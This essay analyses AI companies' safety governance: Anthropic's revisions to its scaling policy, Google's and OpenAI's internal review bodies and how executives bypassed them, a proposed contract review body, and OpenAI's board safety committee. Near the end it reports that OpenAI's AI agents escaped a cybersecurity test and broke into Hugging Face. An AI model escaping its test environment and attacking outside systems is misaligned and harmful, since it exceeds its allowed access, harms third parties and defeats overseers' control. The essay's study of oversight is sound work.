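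Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that at this level the danger came mainly from large numbers of users tricking the model into helping them. This may well be right. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, recalls that staff disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop sophisticated colleagues with authorised access. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available. Still, calling the change "minor" understates it, because it altered which attackers the security standard covered just as the company had to meet that standard.

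### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, with an explanation, on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect, so the public could comment only afterwards. At least one outsider, policy director Chris Painter of the evaluation nonprofit METR, had reviewed an early version, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, list the main losses:

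- Anthropic dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.
- It moved protection against theft by state-backed attackers from its own requirements to a set of recommendations for the whole industry.
- It stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of current capabilities.
- It removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explaining why.
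- It no longer promised an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job.

The last change was awkwardly timed, because Anthropic removed the threshold for an affirmative case two weeks after announcing, on 10 February, that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it. Anthropic had admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, under a separate promise from an earlier launch, so it did some of the work an affirmative case would have required.

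In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade itself against them. It describes the goals as public but not as hard commitments. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous, even after a long laboratory trial on biological risk. Governments had moved slowly. A single company probably could not meet the highest security requirements, some of which outside experts considered currently impossible. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

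Karnofsky thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have placed enormous burdens on the company and so gave it a reason not to. He also worries that the policy directed security staff towards a few measures for protecting model weights and away from dull, general improvements. He wants policies to be "hard to change" for bad reasons, but without a general presumption against changing them.

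His argument about incentives is persuasive. But if burdensome thresholds put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, outsiders have reason to be sceptical of those it made under the old policy, including the one on 10 February.

Painter told TIME that the rewrite showed Anthropic "needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to honour. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the pause was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

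Anthropic published the rewrite on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline in the Pentagon dispute, but the dispute may not have prompted the rewrite. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the policy does not address the two uses in dispute.

The later revisions both strengthen and weaken scrutiny of Anthropic's risk reports. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports. In July it narrowed access to the unredacted versions, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. In version 3.0 it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. The change matters because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too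 much.

### A threshold that moved before Anthropic met it

Anthropic has rewritten one threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. The threshold is meant to mark when AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes self-reinforcing. Under the July 2026 version, it is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic also clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

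Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for its planned sale of shares. Eight days later it filed a second amendment saying that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on what current models had shown. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the amendment is about where the research is heading.

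The February rewrite greatly changed what Anthropic must do at about this level of capability. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, or nearly pausing it, potentially for years. Under the new policy, Anthropic must pursue the goals in its roadmap and report on them. It only recommends that developers, including itself, make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.

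A critic can fairly say that Anthropic removed the burdensome consequence less than nine months before it would have applied. But the November declaration is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's side, because Anthropic announced that it had met a major threshold without waiting for proof from a current model. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong incentive to wait.

Some of the new policy's effect now depends on interpretation. Anthropic promises an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model the company has concluded crosses the threshold. A determination about future models and the general pace of research does not identify such a model, so someone has to decide which models the rule covers. The policy assigns such judgement calls to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

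### What outside trackers can catch

Tracking a policy is simple in principle. A program saves a copy of the page at regular intervals and marks every difference between consecutive copies, and a person decides which differences matter. The saved copies are essential because a company can delete the original. Journalists could show exactly what Google had removed because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, still had a copy.

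Williams and Freund count twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, and most also publish usage policies and other commitments, so there are many documents to monitor for changes. Anthropic helps by publishing redlines, which are marked-up comparisons with the previous version. On its list of versions from May 2026, four of seven revisions have one. The three without are the version that broadened the escape clause, the one that dropped the promise to define tests in advance, and the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic may have omitted a redline for the rewrite because almost all the text would be marked as changed, but this does not explain the omission for the short revision of March 2025. Anyone can still compare the old versions directly.

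Trackers also find deletions that turn out to mean little. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' websites, had noticed that Anthropic had taken down a page of commitments it made under the Biden administration. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would make this clear on its site. The group was right to ask, because outsiders can't tell from a deletion alone whether a company has abandoned a promise or just reorganised its website.

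A count of changes is a poor measure of how much a company has weakened its commitments, because some changes strengthen them. The five changes to its policy that Anthropic listed in July 2026 include both narrower access to risk reports and a new duty to disclose when it redacts them. Comparing texts also cannot detect exceptions, reinterpretations or contracts, so even hourly checks of Google's principles would have found no change on 27 April 2026.

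### Announced weakening and silent change

The February 2026 rewrite gave up more than any other textual change described here, but Anthropic announced it openly and gave reasons that critics could examine. OpenAI's 2024 edit was smaller, but the company described a change of substance as a change of style. Google's 2025 revision falls between these two in openness, because the company announced and explained it but left readers to learn from a newspaper that the two prohibitions were gone. Anthropic has not always been open either, as the broader escape clause and the incomplete summary of its March 2025 revision show.

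Companies have good reasons to revise their published commitments. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat interfaces, and it had to guess which tests would reveal danger and which safeguards would be feasible. A rule based on a wrong guess can waste the time of the people best able to reduce the risk, and staff who think a rule is pointless tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Google's 2018 list also predates the general-purpose models the company now sells. Companies would probably make fewer promises if they could never revise them.

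A company should still disclose when it revises a published commitment. If new evidence shows that the old commitment was a mistake, the company can print the old wording next to the new wording and explain what it learned. Secrecy may justify withholding the details of a contract, but it doesn't justify hiding changes to a promise that is already public.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026, before using it in training, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control above capability and finishing a task, and Microsoft plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027. Critics therefore have some months to object before anyone depends on the text, which readers of Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revisions did not have. But publishing a draft is much easier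 when no product or customer depends on it, so this is only weak evidence of how Microsoft will handle a later, urgent change.

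## Internal review bodies and how they are bypassed

A company can catch a contract that contradicts its published policy only if someone inside compares the two, preferably before an executive signs. Companies can give this job to an internal review body, a committee of employees that examines products, model releases and sometimes contracts.

A review committee's usefulness depends on its procedural rules. If the sales team decides which contracts are sensitive enough to review, it can avoid a review by calling a contract routine. Reviewers also need the full terms early enough to find out whether a filter works, and a way to reach the decision-maker without going through the people they are criticising.

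Some review committees can block a decision, and others can only give advice. A veto gives executives who want a contract a strong reason to keep it away from the committee or to appoint agreeable members. Executives can easily ignore advice, especially if nobody else finds out. They will probably take it more seriously if they must explain in writing why they rejected it, or if they know that staff will hear about the rejection.

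### The drone-swarm contest

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Its entry was among the successful ones, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was dropping out. The company officially cited a lack of "resourcing", though the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

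The records also show that several Google workers on the project were disappointed, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. A Google Public Sector spokesperson said the company had reviewed the project and preferred to focus on work "where our models are most effective", but did not address questions about an ethics review.

This is the best public evidence that a review at Google can change a decision about military work. It is not conclusive, because the records show that the review came before the withdrawal but not that it caused it. Google may really have been short of engineers, though it would be odd to discover that a few weeks after entering. The review took place a year after Google deleted the ban on weapons from its AI principles, so the reviewers apparently did not need the ban to object.

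The contest was easy to judge. Its later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so anyone who read the description could see that the work led towards weapons. The agreement Google signed in April allowed "any lawful government purpose", so a reviewer had no particular use to assess. The Next Web attributes to Google a distinction between selling a general tool and building a weapon. A reviewer who applies that distinction will reject the contest and approve the agreement, even if the Pentagon later uses Gemini for much the same task.

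Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, entered the drone swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its red lines. The company concluded that its entry was consistent with those red lines. The Pentagon did not select the entry.

If Google's real reason for withdrawing was ethical, the "resourcing" explanation kept a useful argument from most employees who objected to the classified agreement. They could not have pointed out that Google had turned down military work on ethical grounds two months earlier, because Bloomberg did not break the story until 28 April, the day after Google signed the agreement. Google had an understandable reason to be tactful, since it was dealing with the same department that was threatening Anthropic over its stated limits, but it could still have told its own staff.

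### Dragonfly

Google's reviewers had much less success with Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which the company began building in 2017. Google required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), executives let the privacy review go ahead but tried to make it a formality.

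Google gave the privacy review to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years. He and his colleagues, six to eight people in all, wanted to check whether state hackers could break into the system and whether Chinese users would control their own data. Zunger recalls that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, responded, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

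Beaumont also tightly controlled the project's documents and discouraged its teams from talking to each other except through his own team. Staff on the project were told not to discuss it with Sundar Pichai, Google's founders or its legal chief, Kent Walker. Some heard they would lose their jobs if they broke the confidentiality rules.

The reviewers still produced a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that China would expect Google to operate as part of its system of policing and surveillance, and that Google would find it difficult or impossible to resist government requests legally. Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was postponed repeatedly. It took place in late June 2017, and Zunger and the security team missed it because nobody had told them about it.

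Zunger believes this was deliberate. Three Google employees who spoke anonymously supported his account of Beaumont's attitude to the review. The missed invitation fits a pattern that all four described, though it could have been a mistake. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, denied on Twitter any "sidelining of privacy and security". Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, points out that Sengupta did not mention his own leading role in the project.

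The privacy team gained real influence only after The Intercept exposed Dragonfly in August 2018. The team later found that managers had also not told it that the project used data from 265.com, a Chinese website Google owned (The Intercept, 2018). It complained, and Google shut down the system that analysed the data. Two sources said this effectively ended work on the search engine, according to GigaLaw's *Google Shuts Down Project for Censored Search Engine in China* (2018). By then American senators, the vice president and 14 human rights groups had also criticised Dragonfly, so the complaint had far more support than Zunger's report.

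### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine new models before release. Former OpenAI staff testified in 2026 about two disputes over this safety board. They were witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, Microsoft and Altman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) reported that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She then had the model reviewed anyway, according to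 AI Directory.

So the board did examine that model. Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also reported that Musk's lawyers cited her evidence when they attacked Altman's credibility. But even if Altman made an honest mistake, the review went ahead only because Murati was senior enough to ask the general counsel herself. An engineer who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had approved would probably have taken his word for it.

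In the other dispute, a model reached the public before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". A joint board is particularly vulnerable to this because each company can release the model through its own products, and the other may find out afterwards.

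### What the companies have changed

Google has reorganised its reviewers several times since Dragonfly. In 2021, after a prominent researcher left, it changed how it reviews research to make the process more consistent and transparent, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). A separate Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the AI principles, carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, as OODA Loop noted.

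Jen Gennai, the founder of Google's responsible AI innovation team, left her role early in 2024. Google moved 90 per cent of the team into trust and safety, part of its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Kent Walker runs that division, so if the same people still review government projects, they report to the executive who defended Google's military work to staff in April 2026.

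Besides DeepMind's Launch Review forum, Google lists "centralized expert risk reviews" for applications and an AGI Futures Council in its February 2026 report. The council consists of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes recommendations about long-term risks. These arrangements cover launches and long-term risks, and Google's descriptions of them do not mention contracts. Either a different group reviewed the drone contest or one of these groups does more than Google describes.

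OpenAI's written rules now make clear that the chief executive may overrule its Safety Advisory Group. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company can evidently stop a release, whether or not it acted on the group's advice here.

Reviewers also depend on colleagues who are willing to bring them problems. In October 2026 three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that the company's handling of their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the Safety Advisory Group may hear about fewer problems, even though its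 formal powers have not changed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for compliance with a policy on catastrophic risk. Microsoft's 2022 responsible AI standard required a central office to review uses that could injure people or threaten human rights. A review triggered by use suits contracts better than one triggered by a launch, because a customer can put an old model to a new use.

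### Turner's proposal

Alex Turner designed a review body for government contracts while trying to stop Google's Pentagon agreement. He published the design as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, with Google's name removed so that other companies could adopt it.

His Defense AI Review Body would check contracts against two standards. The first prohibits using the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. The second prohibits using it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already individually under investigation. The second standard covers data bought from brokers, which OpenAI's original Pentagon contract did not address.

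The chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees to the review body. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work on defence or public-sector sales and deployment, and one from another field, such as the law of armed conflict. Two or three would hold top-secret clearances and give the others unclassified summaries. A public-sector member would step aside if their own team had negotiated the contract, and the body could work with four members.

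A research member of the review body, not the sales team or the lawyers, would judge whether a contract might breach a standard. If it might, the company could not sign until the body had had ten business days to review it, and the body could extend that period once by up to ten more. The body would look at other government contracts within 15 business days after signature. Giving the initial judgment to a research member would have helped in the situation Murati described, because a chief executive could not avoid the review by reporting what the lawyers had said.

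A finding against a contract would not block it, but only the chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead anyway, and they would have to explain why in writing. Turner makes one exception to this advisory role. The company would need the body's approval to remove or modify the monitoring that detects violations or the company's ability to suspend a customer.

Different steps need different votes:

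| Step | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Review a contract already in force | Any two members |
| Maintain a finding after reading the executive's explanation | Majority |
| Send a maintained finding on the use of force to a board committee | Five of seven |
| Send a maintained finding on profiling to a board committee | Six of seven |
| Retire a standard because Congress has passed an adequate law | Five of seven, plus the chief scientist |
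| Declare that the company has seriously impaired the body | Majority |

Turner does not specify a vote for the original finding, but presumably a majority would be enough.

Each year the body would tell the company's AI staff how many findings executives had overruled, at what level, and whether the reviewers still disagreed. Management could change or abolish the body only after giving those staff 30 days' notice and explaining why. Cutting its budget or leaving its seats empty would count as a change. If management tried to abolish the body while findings were unresolved, staff would see those findings. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of Google's quiet removal of the prohibitions in its AI principles.

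He also wants a company lawyer at every meeting, so that attorney-client privilege protects the records from plaintiffs. But under American law a lawyer's presence does not by itself make a discussion privileged, and a court might decide that an engineer's judgement about a targeting system was not legal advice. Reviewers who feared that outcome might write less candid findings.

### An "any lawful use" amendment under Turner's rules

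A company's public-sector unit might negotiate an amendment like Google's, which lets the Pentagon use a general-purpose model on a classified network for any lawful government purpose. Turner gives no explicit rule on whether an amendment counts as a new contract. An executive could argue that it doesn't, and that the reviewers should wait for their yearly check of existing contracts. Any two reviewers could open a review immediately, but the company could sign before the review ended.

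If the amendment does count, a research member would almost certainly say that it might involve targeting or profiling. The ten days start only when the reviewers confirm that they have all the documents, and the reviewers decide which documents that includes. For an "any lawful use" contract, Turner also wants some of them to see the government's legal memoranda on the intended uses. The Pentagon might well refuse to provide these, in which case the ten days might never begin. So reviewers who officially cannot block a contract could delay one indefinitely, as the public-sector unit would quickly point out.

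If the documents do arrive and show that the amendment puts the model on an isolated network, the reviewers have a straightforward reason to find against it. Turner rules out such networks for any use that might involve targeting or profiling, because the company could not monitor that use there.

Both public-sector members would probably have to step aside, leaving the four researchers and the independent member. Turner does not specify whether a majority means most of the seven members or most of those taking part, but the four researchers could form a majority by themselves either way. If one of them found the terms acceptable, the other three would need the independent member's vote to reach a majority of all seven.

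The table shows the latest time for each later step, in business days unless it says otherwise.

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| The reviewers issue their finding | Day 10, or day 20 with an extension |
| The chief scientist receives it | 2 days later |
| The chief scientist goes ahead or refers it to the chief executive | 2 days after that |
| The chief executive decides | No deadline |
| An employee assigned to the work learns of the override | 10 days after asking |
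| Other AI staff learn of it | The next yearly report |

The chief executive could overrule the finding on the day it arrived and sign as soon as the explanation was written. The chief scientist could also approve the contract alone. One of Turner's rules requires the explanation before the company goes ahead, while another allows 30 days for it. He probably meant the 30-day rule for contracts already in force, but he should say so, because an executive in a hurry to sign would otherwise rely on it.

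To sign on 27 April, as Google did, a company would have had to give the reviewers a complete file by 13 April, or by 30 March if the reviewers used the extension. Google was reportedly still negotiating on 16 April, so a full review would probably have delayed the signature by at least several days. The Pentagon's deadline for "any lawful use" terms was in early July, which left plenty of time for a review.

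If both public-sector members step aside, only five members can vote, but a finding on profiling needs six votes to reach a board committee. The board might therefore never hear about a surveillance contract that every eligible reviewer opposed. A finding on the use of force needs five votes, so all the remaining members would have to agree. Turner could fix this by basing the thresholds on the number of members who take part, though he included the board provision partly as something to give up in negotiations.

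If the company signed in April and the yearly report came out in January, most staff would learn about nine months later that executives had overruled the reviewers once. The report would omit the written finding and confidential details of the contract. An employee assigned to the deployment could ask about its status, learn which standard it breached, and refuse to keep working on it. Turner would also let a reviewer who resigned over the handling of a finding immediately tell all AI staff the general nature of the disagreement.

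Google's staff learned about the real agreement from the press within a day, so Turner's system might not have informed them sooner. Its main advantage is that it requires a written explanation. Pichai could still have signed, but he or Dean would first have had to answer a specific technical objection in writing, such as that nobody at Google could monitor the model. Writing that answer might have led Google to ask for better terms, and if it hadn't, there would at least have been a record of why.

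### Dependence on one chief scientist

The chief scientist appoints the reviewers, can remove them by giving the others a written explanation, and can overrule their findings. Turner designed the role with Dean in mind, but a chief scientist who liked the Pentagon's terms could fill the research seats with people who agreed. That might be worse than having no review body, because the reviewers would approve contracts that deserved an objection and executives could cite their approval to worried staff.

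Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company in which Google is investing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Under Turner's plan for such a departure, the reviewers' chair, whom Dean would have chosen, would have taken over Dean's powers, and AI staff would have heard about the change within seven days. This would have protected the reviewers from a hostile successor, but it would have let the chair vote for a finding and then decide whether to overrule it. The chair would also have appointed new members, and Google's executives might reasonably have objected to a committee that chose its own members.

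Google could also have disputed the succession. Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet in the same reorganisation, and Google could have argued that Dean's powers over the body had passed to him. Turner's proposal has no rule for handing the powers back to a new chief scientist. Dividing the power to make appointments among several people from the start would make the reviewers less dependent on any one of them. It would also have made the proposal harder to adopt in the spring of 2026, because Turner would have had to persuade others as well as Dean.

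## Boards, trusts and board safety committees

Turner's reviewers could have made Sundar Pichai explain himself in writing, but only a board can overrule or replace a chief executive. A board can also demand any information the company has and reserve decisions for itself, for instance by requiring its approval for every military contract. David Schizer, an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, told the court that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a nonprofit's board. He said the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

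Directors can use these powers only on matters they know about. Most of them have other jobs, meet a few times a year and read papers that executives prepare. If a board asks to approve all "major" contracts, an executive usually decides which ones are major, so directors may not know to ask about the rest.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned as chief executive within a week. Many of the participants later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2026) lists the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley among the witnesses.

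Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes her conclusion that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role."

Altman has a reasonable defence on ChatGPT. OpenAI released it as a research preview, using technology similar to what it already sold, and few people there expected it to become the company's main product. But this is why a board cannot rely on executives to identify the important decisions. An executive who honestly misjudges the importance of a product launch could just as easily misjudge that of an amendment to a Pentagon prototype contract.

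Toner had also complained that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, according to Lopatto. This plausibly explains why he held the position, but not why he did not tell the board.

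The complaints that led to the dismissal came from two of the company's most senior technical people, who had access to the board that few researchers would have had. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, supplied the documents behind the decision. Murati was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

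Sutskever set out his case in a 52-page memo to the outside directors. He testified that he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Much of his evidence had come from Murati. He suggested in the memo other people the directors might talk to, but he did not know whether they had and never discussed it with them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." The memo gave the directors information that did not come through the chief executive, but the secrecy this required made it hard for them to check it.

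After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. In March 2024, the company published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

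WilmerHale's finding on safety is more compatible with Toner's account than it first seems, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells it before it has evidence that any product is dangerous. The finding is evidence against the popular story that the directors had discovered an alarming model.

Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy, Axios reported. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that former directors described him as resisting their oversight. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told his directors in 2023.

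The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lost the dispute because more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and they had given those employees almost no explanation. A board that learns and acts in secret cannot expect much support from staff, even those who might have shared its concerns.

### What OpenAI's safety committee may do

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, the board gave the committee more authority, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

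The committee became more important when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have challenged the plan in court. Both agreed not to object in exchange for commitments listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

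The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, oversees "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. It can order extra safeguards or halt a release even when the release falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

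Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can observe every meeting of its board and board committees. He receives all the information directors regularly get, and anything else they get about safety and security.

When the company's directors deal with safety and security issues, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets directors balance the two. The directors could therefore consider revenue from the Pentagon agreement only if the agreement was an ordinary sale rather than a safety and security issue.

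### Whether the committee's remit covers contracts

Neither attorney general's document mentions customer contracts. The table shows what triggers each safeguard and whether a contract to put a model on a classified network would trigger it.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Would a classified contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's approval right | Company actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models | Arguably, if a new network counts as deployment |
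| Committee's power to halt a release | Release of a model or AI system | Unclear if the model is already on sale |
| Foundation's written approval | Six kinds of change, such as a new mission or a sale of major assets | No |
| Kolter's right to attend and receive papers | A board or committee meeting, or information going to directors | Only if executives inform the board |
| Notice to California | Certain changes to control, the mission, the Foundation's rights, the headquarters or the committee's authority | No |

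OpenAI's defence of the agreement supports a broad reading of "deployment", because it relied on the safety stack, the cloud and the cleared engineers, which are safety practices for deploying a model. But the committee oversees "processes and practices", which could mean that it approves OpenAI's general method for handling sensitive customers and leaves each sale to management. A few part-time directors also could not review every contract.

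The contract that creates the approval right probably defines its scope in more detail. OpenAI must give California's attorney general a copy but has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, asks OpenAI to disclose the relevant wording and the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority. Until OpenAI does, the public cannot determine the scope of the right.

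No known public record shows that the committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking whether the committee had reviewed the agreement or had any say in its terms. The final talks were hurried and left a part-time committee very little time to act, but there was enough time to phone its chair. Retired general Paul Nakasone, a former head of both U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, was on the committee and could have judged the terms.

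The committee's silence is weak evidence that it did nothing. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, under oath in the Musk trial, he said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. The committee evidently does more than it announces, so it may also have reviewed the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI could say whether it did without revealing those terms.

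### What reaches the committee

Kolter's observer seat gives him the same information as the company's directors, which helps only if they are well informed. In November 2022, Toner and her fellow directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and an observer seat would not have given Kolter earlier notice. His rights do not oblige executives to tell the board about a contract.

Important information can also fail to get past staff well below the executives. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not public whether OpenAI's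 board safety committee knew about any of this before the attack. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

A committee with its own staff could look for such problems instead of waiting to hear about them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has anyone assigned to oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can halt the company's releases, although he was answering a question about safety researchers and may not have been thinking of the committee.

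Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the employees and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the board can use this provision to get more from the company.

That board may be reluctant to press the company, because nearly all its members also sit on the company's board. Until September 2026 Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not. Not For Private Gain reports that six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two firms that are large customers. The critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A director whose firm depends on OpenAI has a reason to avoid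 a fight with its management. Such ties don't show that anyone neglected a duty, and directors who understand the industry will often have some.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. According to the Foundation's announcement, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, like Kolter, will be only an observer on the company's board. His appointment fulfilled a promise to California about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. The committee benefits more than that ratio suggests, because it gained someone with direct experience of training models to behave safely.

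Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," and does not present his arrival as a reason to trust the company. The committee's proceedings are confidential, which makes its work difficult to judge by that standard.

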